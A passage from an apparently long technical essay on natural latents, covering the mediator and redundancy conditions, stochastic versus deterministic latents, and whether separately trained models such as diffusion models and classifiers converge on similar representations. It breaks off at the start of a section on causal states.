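Suppose someone takes a random pair of new shoes from a warehouse. $X_1$ is the left shoe and $X_2$ the right, and for each shoe the agents note its size and whether it has a scuff. Half the pairs are size 38 and half are size 39. The factory scuffs one in five of the size 38 shoes and one in two of the size 39 shoes, independently for each shoe. The joint distribution is then:

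| Left shoe | Right: 38, clean | Right: 38, scuffed | Right: 39, clean | Right: 39, scuffed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38, clean | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 38, scuffed | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 39, clean | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 39, scuffed | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A latent $\Lambda$ **mediates** between the observables if they are independent of one another given $\Lambda$:

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid\lambda)=P(x_1\mid\lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\lambda).$$

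Size mediates between the two shoes, meaning that once the size is known, a scuff on the left shoe doesn't change the chance of a scuff on the right. When the size is unknown, a scuff on the left raises that chance from 35% to 41%, because it makes size 39 more likely.

When mediation holds only roughly, the error is the conditional mutual information $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$, the average number of bits that the observables still share once the latent is known. Wentworth and Lorell write the error as the divergence between the true joint distribution and one in which mediation holds, which gives the same number for two observables.

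A latent $R$ is **redundant** if each observable alone determines it, so that $R=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. For example, either shoe in a pair is enough to determine the size. Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a bicycle's colour in a photograph, which can be determined from any small patch of the bicycle. The redundancy error in bits is the larger of $H(R\mid X_1)$ and $H(R\mid X_2)$.

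A **natural latent** is both a mediator and redundant. Many latents meet only one condition. The size together with the warehouse shelf is a mediator, but it isn't redundant, because neither shoe shows which shelf it came from. If the warehouse also stocked size 40, the answer to "is it larger than 38?" would be redundant, but it wouldn't be a mediator, because it wouldn't distinguish 39s from 40s.

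### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates and $R$ is redundant, then $R$ is a function of $\Lambda$. For example, anyone who can explain why left and right shoes go together must have the size in their latents, perhaps as a stock code. $\Lambda$ and $R$ may come from different agents' models, but we can put them in one distribution by drawing $X_1$ and $X_2$ and letting each agent infer its latent from them. The proof of the exact case takes four steps.

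1. Fix any possible value $\lambda$ of the mediator. Given $\lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too.
2. Both of these equal $R$. Given $\lambda$, then, $R$ is independent of itself.
3. Let $p$ be the probability that $R=r$ given $\lambda$. The probability that both copies equal $r$ is $p$, because they are the same variable, and also $p^2$, because they are independent. So $p=p^2$, and $p$ is 0 or 1.
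4. Each $\lambda$ therefore leaves only one possible value of $R$.

The argument survives small errors. To see how they add up, split the uncertainty about $R$ into the part that remains after learning $X_1$ and the part that $X_1$ removes:

$$H(R\mid\Lambda)=H(R\mid\Lambda,X_1)+I(R;X_1\mid\Lambda).$$

Extra knowledge never increases average uncertainty, so the first term on the right is at most $H(R\mid X_1)$. For the other term, note that $X_1$ shares at least as much information with the pair $(R,X_2)$ as with $R$ alone:

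$$I(R;X_1\mid\Lambda)\le I(X_2;X_1\mid\Lambda)+I(R;X_1\mid\Lambda,X_2)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+H(R\mid X_2).$$

Adding the pieces gives

$$H(R\mid\Lambda)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+H(R\mid X_1)+H(R\mid X_2).$$

With a mediation error of $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and a redundancy error of at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ for each observable, the bound is $\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$. Wentworth and Lorell derive it differently, using rules for manipulating diagrams of probability distributions. The bound assumes that Alice's and Bob's predictions match exactly, because mixing in a tiny amount of another distribution can break the guarantee, as the next section explains.

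### The guarantee and its converse

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Every mediator determines it because it is redundant, so it is the smallest mediator, and any other contains all its information and possibly more. As a mediator, it also determines every redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent. If Alice and Bob both choose natural latents for the same observables, each latent therefore determines the other. The two can differ only in how they label the values, as when Alice writes "38" and "39" and Bob writes "small" and "large".

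Alice is now guaranteed that if her latent is natural and Bob's mediates, hers is a function of his, with an error of at most his mediation error plus twice her redundancy error. Her own mediation error doesn't appear in this bound, but she still needs mediation because without it she could use a constant as her latent. A constant is a function of anything Bob might have, but it carries no information.

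Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if hers is a natural latent. Bob could use all of $X_1$ as his latent. Once we fix the left shoe, it is trivially independent of the right shoe, so $X_1$ is a mediator. By the same argument, so is $X_2$. A guarantee that covers every possible Bob must cover both choices, so Alice's latent must be a function of the left shoe alone and also of the right shoe alone, which is the redundancy condition. If the guarantee only needs to hold within $\epsilon$ bits, her redundancy errors must still be at most $\epsilon$.

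This converse relies on Bob having rather strange latents. For example, he might model the right shoe by memorising every detail of the left one, which explains little and which few scientists would accept. If Alice could assume that Bob keeps his latents compact, she might be able to guarantee translation for latents that are not natural. Wentworth and Lorell claim necessity only when there are no further constraints on Bob.

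The guarantee also covers only what information a latent contains, not how easily anyone could extract it. Suppose Bob stores the shoe size in an encrypted form that his own model can decode. Alice's latent is still a function of his, but she may never find the function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to talk would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

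They still see a use for the theorem in science. Suppose an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a future theory explains all the dependence between those parts. If the old theory's concept is a natural latent over them, the new theory must contain it in some form. The old theorist can check whether the concept is a natural latent without knowing the new theory.

They also give two informal arguments that learners will tend to use natural latents. A system that predicts one observable from another through a narrow channel saves capacity by passing on only the smallest mediator. A system that must keep working when any one of its inputs fails benefits from tracking information that every input carries. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a theorem, and a system with plenty of capacity has no such reason to discard other information.

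### Two batches of a thousand flips

Carol's coin is a numerical example of the bound. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be her two batches of 1,000 flips, $\Lambda$ the bias (with every value equally likely beforehand), and $R$ the median of the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its median exactly, while the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell put the larger redundancy error into the general bound and conclude that knowing the bias leaves at most $0+2\times0.058$, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median.

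One of the two redundancy errors is zero, so keeping them separate halves the bound from 0.12 bits to 0.058 bits. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits, because the bias predicts a batch better than another batch does. If $h$ bits of uncertainty remain about a variable, the best guess at its value is wrong with probability at most $h/2$. Under the 0.12-bit bound, the best guess at the median from the bias is therefore wrong at most 6% of the time. The true rate is a little over 1%.

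The median is redundant, but it is far from being a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, since the number of heads in one is a good guide to the number in the other. Given the median, they still share about 2.9 bits. If one batch contains 900 heads, the next will probably have about 900 too, and knowing only that heads came up more often than tails would not be enough to predict that.

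The example also shows why it helps to group observables into large chunks. With one flip per batch, the median is the flip itself, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next flip. Batches of three leave 0.77 bits. For large batches, the uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so 4,000 flips per batch would leave about 0.03 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. Any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, but the theorem requires each observable to determine the latent on its own, and one roll gives very little information about the bias. Their general bound also grows with the number of observables. Grouping the rolls into two observables of 500 each solves both problems, because the theorem needs only two observables that are informative enough.

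### When natural latents exist

Redundancy requires $f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ with probability 1. Wentworth and Lorell describe this as a deterministic constraint between the observables, in which some feature of one always equals some feature of the other. Mediation requires the observables to be independent given the value of that feature. An exact natural latent exists if and only if some deterministic constraint meets this condition. In the table of shoes, the possible combinations fall into separate blocks, one for each size, and the left and right shoes are independent within each block.

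Exact constraints are rare outside invented examples, and the cases that interest Wentworth and Lorell are approximate. One example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The temperature can be estimated precisely from any small chunk that still contains a great many molecules, so the estimates from all such chunks are nearly the same. Molecular motion is chaotic, so the detailed states of two well-separated chunks should be almost independent given the temperature. Temperature should therefore be an approximate natural latent over the chunks.

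Something similar should happen in any process that preserves one feature of its state and scrambles the rest. If someone stirs a cup of coffee for a minute, the amount of sugar stays the same, while the final pattern of swirls has almost nothing to do with the initial one. The amount of sugar is then an approximate natural latent between the two moments. Wentworth and Lorell offer the gas example and the general claim about such processes as intuition, without calculating any errors.

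Many distributions have no natural latent. Suppose it rains on half of all mornings and half of all afternoons, and the morning and afternoon of a day match 90% of the time. A wet morning can precede a wet or a dry afternoon, so any feature that can be determined from either the morning or the afternoon alone must have the same value for both kinds of afternoon. By the same reasoning, it must have the same value for both kinds of morning. The only such feature is a constant, which explains none of the 0.53 bits of information that the morning and afternoon share.

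Here Bob can use the morning's weather as his latent, or the afternoon's, or a hidden wet or dry weather pattern that each half of the day matches about 95% of the time. All three mediate perfectly and give the same predictions. But the morning's weather leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the afternoon's, so a Bob who used one could not reliably translate his latent into that of a Bob who used the other. The theorem gives no reason to expect learners to converge in this case. How much of the world is like the shoes and how much is like the rain is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how the learners divide up the world. Condensation, which includes natural latents as a special case, is intended to cover a wider range of models.

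### Latents that the data never settle

The bias of Carol's coin mediates perfectly, and each batch gives a good estimate of it. Yet it is not a natural latent by the definition above, because no finite number of flips determines the exact value of a continuous quantity. The same goes for the exact temperature of a gas. Before 2025, Wentworth and Lorell mostly used a looser definition that includes such cases. They call a latent that meets it a stochastic natural latent, and they call one that meets the definition above deterministic, a term they introduced in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. The two definitions set limits on these quantities:

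| Condition | Stochastic | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$ | $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$ |
| $X_1$ suffices | $I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)$ | $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ |
| $X_2$ suffices | $I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)$ | $H(\Lambda\mid X_2)$ |

A stochastic natural latent may remain uncertain after we have seen all the data. Each observable only has to reveal nearly as much about the latent as the two do together. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because $X_2$ cannot provide more information about $\Lambda$ than the uncertainty that remains once we know $X_1$.

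A reader's comment under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell (∃ means "there exists"), gives an example. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up, and your goose pimples disappear, at about the same temperature. You can tell from the mirror which side of that threshold the room is on, and checking your skin then adds almost no information. You can't tell the exact temperature from either. Temperature is a stochastic natural latent here, and "above or below the threshold" is a deterministic one.

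Stochastic natural latents offer a weaker guarantee. Alice can be sure only that Bob's latent contains whatever the data reveal about hers. If she appended the result of an unrelated dice roll to her latent, it would still qualify, but Bob could not recover the roll. Such latents are easier to find, though. Wentworth and Lorell note that one can search a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

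They therefore conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with small errors, a deterministic one exists with errors not much larger. Only the approximate case is difficult to prove. If the stochastic errors are all zero, the possible combinations must form blocks like those of the shoes, and the block label is a deterministic natural latent.

Carol's coin illustrates what the conjecture requires. A second batch doubles the data, which narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and so adds half a bit of information about the bias, however large the batches are. The three errors for the bias, a stochastic latent, are therefore 0, ½ and ½, or 1 bit in total. For a deterministic latent, Carol could divide the scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal bands and record the band that contains the first batch's share of heads. The first batch determines the band, the second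 leaves about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about it, and given the band the batches still share about 1 bit. The total is about 1.4 bits, so in this case determinism adds only about 0.4 bits of error.

### A proof, a flaw and a second proof

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the conjecture. In August they announced their own proof, with deterministic errors at most about nine times the stochastic ones. They first resampled the latent, replacing $\Lambda$ with a new value drawn from its distribution given $X_1$ alone. Once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ then gives no further information about the latent, so one of the stochastic errors is zero. They then looked for the best latents with that property and showed that merging some of their values would make them deterministic. In the bathroom example, this would merge all the temperatures at which the mirror fogs.

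The proof depended on the resampling step approximately preserving the other conditions, which Wentworth and Lorell thought they had shown in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they discovered the step was invalid while trying to learn the proof and improve its bound. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that resampling can multiply the error without limit.

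Lorell rescued part of the argument in October 2025, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions $U$ and $V$ with their average:

$$JS(U\,\|\,V)=\tfrac12D_{KL}\!\left(U\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{U+V}{2}\right)+\tfrac12D_{KL}\!\left(V\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{U+V}{2}\right).$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds one bit, and its square root behaves like a distance, so going directly from $U$ to $V$ is never longer than going through a third distribution. Kullback-Leibler divergence lacks this second property. A reader of Lorell's post suggested that Kullback-Leibler divergence also hides errors in combinations of values that are rare under the original distribution but become common after resampling.

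In this new measure, the latent starts with redundancy errors $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ and mediation error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$. After resampling from $X_1$, one redundancy error is zero, the other is at most $(2\sqrt{\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{\epsilon_2})^2$, and the mediation error is at most $(2\sqrt{\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{med}}})^2$. If all three errors start at the same size, none grows by more than a factor of nine. But the new measure fixes only the resampling step. Lorell was unsure whether to adopt it more generally, and the diagram rules behind the mediator theorem rely on errors in separate parts of a model adding up, which is a property of Kullback-Leibler divergence.

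Harwood and Gillen then tried to prove the conjecture themselves and failed, but their numerical searches suggested that it was true. For two observables that are each yes or no with equal probability, like the rainy mornings and afternoons, the best deterministic total was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic one. Searches over observables with three values each found ratios of about 1.79, though the optimiser often got stuck on poor solutions.

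A constant and a copy of $X_1$ are always available as fallback latents. The constant has a total error of $I(X_1;X_2)$, and the copy has a total error of $H(X_1\mid X_2)$. In the rain example, these errors are 0.53 and 0.47 bits, and no deterministic latent has a lower error than the copy. The hidden weather pattern, taken as a stochastic latent, has a total error of only 0.34 bits.

Harwood and Gillen hoped to show that whenever all the fallbacks are poor, every stochastic latent must be poor too. A comment on their post gave a counterexample in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are strings of random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but if the strings are 200 bits long, every fallback has an error of 100 bits.

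On 11 August 2026, Lorell posted a proof of the full conjecture in the original measure. It shows that there is a fixed number $C$ such that, for every distribution over two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most $C$ times the total stochastic error of any latent. Lorell's proof gives $C=1771$. Other contributors have since reduced this to 698 and then to 96, and have proved that no value below 1.948 would work. This lower limit is above the largest ratio that Harwood and Gillen found, so their searches had missed the worst cases. There is now also a proof for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

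Lorell spent about a month producing the proof with the help of large language models and published it only in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. This makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one. There is some independent evidence against a mismatch, because another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean without AI and used Lorell's files to prove that version too. The result also passed a checking program designed to catch cheating. Together, these checks are very strong evidence that the theorem is true, but nobody has yet published an explanation of why it is true that a person could follow.

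The theorem bounds only the sum of the errors. If the deterministic latent may have no more mediation error than the stochastic one, its redundancy errors can be larger by more than any constant factor. Consider a latent for the rain that records the morning's weather on a random 1% of days and is blank on the rest. It explains 1% of the shared information, with a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent that explains at least as much has redundancy errors of at least 0.47 bits in total, about a hundred times as much, and this ratio grows without limit as the recorded days become rarer. The example does not rule out a version of the theorem that lets both kinds of error grow by a constant factor, because a constant latent would then qualify whenever the recorded days are rare.

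The size of $C$ currently limits the theorem's practical use. With $C=96$, a stochastic latent needs a total error of about 0.01 bits to guarantee a deterministic latent with an error of at most 1 bit. For Carol's coin, the theorem only guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, while a constant latent already achieves 3.9 bits and the ten bands achieve about 1.4. Reducing $C$ to about 2 would make the guarantee useful for latents like the bias. Alice's original guarantee doesn't depend on $C$, since it uses the deterministic definition from the start.

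## When predictions agree only approximately

The theorems about natural latents and next-token predictors assume that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. Separately trained models almost never do, but they may come close, and a theorem that held for nearly equal predictions would be enough for most purposes.

### Diffusion models trained on different pictures

The best evidence that generative models can converge on the same predictions comes from diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The network that removes the noise, called a denoiser, learns by estimating original pictures from noisy copies. The best possible denoiser $f^*$ returns the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind a noisy one, weighted by their probability. It depends only on the distribution of the pictures, so two learners that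 both found it would make the same predictions. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, also show that the excess error of a learned denoiser $f$ limits how far its distribution $p_f$ can be from the true distribution $p$:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_f)\le\int_0^\infty\big(\mathrm{MSE}(f,\sigma^2)-\mathrm{MSE}(f^*,\sigma^2)\big)\,\sigma^{-3}\,d\sigma,$$

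where MSE is the average squared error and $\sigma$ is the noise level.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues shrank photographs of celebrities' faces to 80 by 80 pixels, removed near-duplicates and trained two networks of the same design on sets that had no picture in common. Both networks then generated pictures from the same starting noise. With 100 or fewer training pictures each, the networks reproduced pictures from their own sets. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of their training pictures. With 100,000, they generated nearly identical faces that didn't resemble any picture in either set. The team found the same pattern with photographs of bedrooms, where smaller networks reached this agreement with only 20,000 pictures at 32 by 32 pixels.

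The two networks do not agree perfectly. They generated different faces from one noise sample, and their paths separated about halfway through generation.

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared seven diffusion models that differed in architecture, training objective and sampling procedure but were all trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. For each pair of models, the team generated pictures from the same 10,000 samples of starting noise and counted how often the two pictures from a sample scored above 0.6 on a measure designed to detect copies. Even for the least similar pair of models, the pictures scored above 0.6 about 70% of the time. When the team trained a second model entirely on pictures generated by a first, the figure for those two models was 80%.

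### What the diffusion models agree about

The starting noise works like a latent, because the rest of the process is deterministic, so the noise determines which picture comes out. Once the distribution of pictures is fixed, the standard sampling procedure fixes the path from each noise sample to its picture. The models share this procedure because their programmers chose it, much as two factor analysis programs may share a rule for choosing a rotation. The experiments are therefore evidence of similar predictions, but they don't show that the networks use similar concepts internally.

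Two variational autoencoders, or two generative adversarial networks (an older kind of image generator), could have identical predictive distributions and still turn the same noise into different pictures. This is because such models start from Gaussian latents that allow any rotation, as Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) point out in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*. Zhang and colleagues report that these models rarely map the same noise to the same picture, but it doesn't follow, as they infer, that the models fail to learn the true distribution.

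Much of the agreement between diffusion models may also come from fairly simple statistics. Wang and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces. All four models generated similar pictures from the same noise. The team then considered the best *linear* denoiser, which can learn only the mean $\mu$ of the pictures and the covariance $\Sigma$ of their pixels. It turns the starting noise $x_T$, with noise level $\sigma_T$, into the picture

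$$x_0=\mu+\Sigma^{1/2}(\Sigma+\sigma_T^2I)^{-1/2}(x_T-\mu).$$

In effect, it scales the noise in each direction according to how much the pictures vary in that direction. The two sets of faces gave nearly identical linear predictions, which also looked rather like the networks' pictures. When the team divided the data so that the means or variances differed, the networks agreed much less. However, the pictures closest to the linear prediction were only slightly more consistent between the two sets (a correlation of 0.24), so the means and variances probably don't fully explain the agreement.

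Agreement also doesn't show that the models are right. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a denoiser on artificial pictures of discs that varied in only five ways. At low noise, the ideal denoiser would preserve those five kinds of variation and remove everything else, but the network also preserved some wave-like patterns. Two networks with this bias could converge on the same mistake.

Language models trained on the same data with different seeds also make somewhat different predictions. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares nine such versions of Pythia-410M, a small research model. Two of them had sudden jumps in training loss, and their final predictions were much further from the others'.

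How similar two models look depends on the measure. Earlier studies often correlated the models' surprisals, the negative log-probabilities they gave to the tokens that actually came next. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) notes that two untrained models can both be close to uniform, and so nearly agree, while their surprisals have almost no correlation. Conversely, two models that differ only in how strongly they favour common words have almost perfectly correlated surprisals. The paper instead uses the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is a sensible way to compare predictions but a poor guide to how similar the models' latents are.

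### The tiny mixtures counterexample

In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell describe a channel that receives a string $X_1$ of a million random bits and outputs another string, $X_2$. If the channel works, the output is a copy of the input. If it is broken, the output is an unrelated random string. Call these two distributions $P_0$ and $Q_0$. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, and Bob is almost certain that it is broken:

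$$P=(1-\epsilon)P_0+\epsilon Q_0,\qquad Q=(1-\epsilon)Q_0+\epsilon P_0,\qquad \epsilon=2^{-50}.$$

A pair of strings drawn from Alice's distribution almost always matches. She gives each matching pair a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Bob's probability is about $2^{-50}$ times hers, because he expects a match only if the channel works. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of her probability to his is about 50, so $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is about 50 bits. The same calculation for pairs that don't match shows that $D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is also about 50 bits. The data is two million bits long, so the divergence in either direction is about 0.000025 bits per bit of data.

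Alice can use the input string as her latent. It mediates perfectly, and the output determines it unless the channel is broken, so her redundancy error is about $2^{-50}\times1{,}000{,}000$, or a billionth of a bit. Bob can use a constant, which is perfectly redundant and also has a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are very nearly natural, yet Alice's contains a million bits of information and Bob's contains none.

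Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to strings of $N$ bits and a mixing weight of $2^{-M}$. The divergence is then about $M$ bits, the errors are about $N/2^M$ bits, and the latents differ by $N$ bits. With $N=1{,}000$ and $M=20$, the divergence is about 20 bits and the errors are about 0.001 bits, but the latents differ by 1,000 bits. No bound that depends only on the divergence and the errors can rule out such cases.

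The mediator theorem still holds, since it concerns a single distribution. Under Bob's distribution, the output gives almost no information about the input, so Alice's latent has a redundancy error of nearly a million bits and Bob has no reason to use it.

A sufficiently small divergence would preserve the guarantee, but how small it must be depends on the size of the observables. Suppose Alice's latent is a function of $X_1$ with at most $2^N$ values, and let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the two agents' distributions. Replacing her distribution with Bob's then increases her redundancy error by at most about $\delta N$ bits, plus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\delta$. If the divergence is $D$ bits, $\delta$ is at most $\sqrt{D\ln2/2}$. For million-bit strings, a divergence of three trillionths of a bit would keep the added error to about one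 bit, but real models are unlikely to agree that closely.

### Repairing the counterexample

Fifty bits is a fairly large divergence, since a single pair of strings would normally be enough to tell which of the two agents was right, with a likelihood ratio of $2^{50}$ to one. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the two distributions are intuitively very different and that another measure of closeness might suit the problem better, but they would still prefer to keep Kullback-Leibler divergence because it fits the rest of information theory.

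They partly fix this by having each agent redraw every observable from its distribution given all the others, and use the redrawn values as the latent instead. Alice's redrawn strings are almost always copies of the original strings. Bob's are almost always random noise, but each has a $2^{-50}$ chance of being a copy. The two latents still typically differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal. But Alice and Bob now nearly agree about what any particular value would imply about the data, and their inferences from a given value differ by only about 100 bits on average. For instance, if the two redrawn strings match, Bob also concludes that the original strings matched.

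In a later addition to the post, Wentworth and Lorell prove that this kind of agreement holds in general, with a bound that grows linearly with the number of observables. If the agents' distributions over $n$ observables have a divergence of $D$, the chain rule for divergence implies that redrawing each observable adds at most another $D$. The total for the data and the latent together is therefore at most $(n+1)D$, and the disagreement about what the latent means cannot exceed this total. The limit is 150 bits in the channel example, and it would be 5,050 bits with 100 observables and the same divergence. Wentworth and Lorell call the bound mediocre and suggest working with only a few observables at a time.

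In this example, a simpler latent is also natural for both agents. It equals the shared string if the two strings match, and a blank if they don't. Its errors are below $10^{-13}$ bits, which is better than either of their original latents, so Alice and Bob don't have to disagree. Bob's constant differs from this latent only when the strings match, which he expects to happen once in $2^{50}$ draws, so switching between them hardly changes his average error.

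One commenter on the post suggests that a realistic agent would do something similar, keeping a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis about the channel instead of looking for one latent that covers the mixture. The commenter also questions whether the sensitivity is a defect. A short report of a decisive experiment can make neuroscientists replace one theory of the brain with another, and their concepts should then change.

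Another reply is that two models trained on slightly different datasets probably don't differ the way Alice and Bob do. This is plausible, because the disagreements between real models are often spread thinly over the data, with neither model missing a major regularity that the other has found. But small disagreements add up. Two language models that differ by only 0.01 bits per token differ by 1,000 bits over a book of 100,000 tokens. The total divergence therefore doesn't show whether two models have many trivial differences or one fundamental difference.

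### Similar outputs from dissimilar representations

The same difficulty arises with Roeder's theorem that next-token predictors with equal predictions have linearly related representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the divergence between two models of this form can be arbitrarily small while their representations remain far from linearly related.

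Their construction uses four labels in two dimensions. Suppose Alice's network classifies pictures, and its vectors for "cat", "dog", "car" and "ship" have length 10 and point east, north, west and south. The network represents each picture by a vector of length 1 in the direction of the correct label. Bob's network is the same, except that the directions for "dog" and "car" are swapped, for both the labels and the pictures.

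Shown a cat, both networks give "cat" a probability of 99.99%. Alice's gives "dog" a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and "car" about 1 in 485 million, while Bob's swaps these two probabilities. The divergence between their predictions is only 0.00065 bits. Yet no linear map takes Alice's representations to Bob's, because a linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, and the vectors for cats and cars are opposite in Alice's network but at right angles in Bob's.

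Making the label vectors longer reduces the divergence further without changing the representations of the pictures. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linearly related, stayed at about 0.001. Two networks can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have very different representations.

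To obtain a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues replace the divergence with a distance based on log-probabilities, which gives rare labels much more influence. For models $p$ and $p'$ and a label $y$, its main ingredient is

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p')}\right]},$$

where $\psi(y;p)$ is the standard deviation, over inputs $x$, of the log-odds between $y$ and a fixed reference label. The distance takes the largest such value over the labels, along with similar terms that compare inputs. If it is at most $\epsilon$, then the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. The bound therefore says nothing unless $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. That is 0.25 for two dimensions, but only 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2.

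In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the team trained networks with two-dimensional representations from different seeds. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, but between automobiles and horses in another. The two had almost equal test losses, of 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This shows that about equally good networks can arrange their concepts differently. It is weaker evidence about networks with nearly equal predictions, because the divergence between these two was about 1.1, which is large for a choice among ten labels. The new distance was about 1.55, far too large for the theorem to apply. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also makes such rearrangements more likely than in a normal network.

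Another experiment gives more reason to expect convergence. The team trained networks of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, on an artificial classification task, with 20 seeds per width. Wider networks made closer predictions, as measured by the new distance, and had more similar representations.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove a similar guarantee for a simpler distance. A network's logits are the scores that it converts into probabilities, and the logit distance $d_{\text{logit}}$ is the root mean square difference between two networks' logits, after each network's logits have been shifted to average zero. If both networks give every label a probability of at least $\tau$ (with $\tau<1/3$), then

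$$2\,d_{KL}\le d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{KL},$$

where $d_{KL}$ is the average divergence in natural units. A small divergence does then imply a small logit distance, but in practice the upper bound is too weak to be useful. In a language model with 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 0.00002, so the factor in front of $d_{KL}$ is at least 23 million.

The team then tested distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. Students trained in the usual way, by minimising the divergence, could match the predictions while losing much of the structure of the teacher's representations. On a dataset with labelled visual attributes, a linear classifier could barely recover those attributes from such a student's representations. Students trained to match the logits preserved the attributes much better. This is stronger evidence than the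 CIFAR-10 experiment because both kinds of student were trained to reproduce the same predictions.

### Why rare cases matter

Both counterexamples work because Kullback-Leibler divergence averages disagreements, weighting each by the probability of the outcome. Alice's and Bob's classifiers give the label "dog" to a cat with probabilities that differ by a factor of 22,000. That is a disagreement of 14.4 bits, but Alice's network gives the label a probability of only 1 in 22,000, so it adds just 0.00065 bits to the average. Ordinary training minimises the same kind of average, so it does little to make a network accurate in such cases, even though representations and latents may depend heavily on them.

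The two results differ in other respects. The tiny mixtures example makes no assumptions about how the agents work, and it shows a loss of information, since nobody could recover Alice's million-bit string from Bob's constant. But it needs enormous observables and a divergence of many bits. Nielsen's result requires both networks to have the same form of output and the same number of dimensions, and it holds however small the divergence becomes. The disagreement it shows is milder, though. In the example with four labels, each network's representation is still a function of the other's, because both reveal the correct label, but the function isn't linear.

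Diffusion models may also disagree mainly about unusual cases. Zhang and colleagues used them to fill in missing parts of pictures, which requires adjusting each denoising step to fit the visible part. Networks of the same broad type still produced similar results, but convolutional networks agreed with transformers much less than before. They suggest the adjustments may give the denoisers inputs unlike any in their training data, though they did not test this. If they are right, the agreement on ordinary noise shows only that the networks have learned similar functions for the inputs they usually receive.

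## Causal states: the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future

The rainy mornings and afternoons had no natural latent, so learners could explain them with different latents. Learners have much less freedom when they must predict the future from the past. At noon, a learner predicting the afternoon can use only what it has already seen, and the morning's weather is the smallest summary that loses no predictive information. Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random sequences, generalises this to a uniqueness theorem. The theorem holds even if learners use different classes of models, but their predictions must match exactly.

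### From sufficient statistics to causal states

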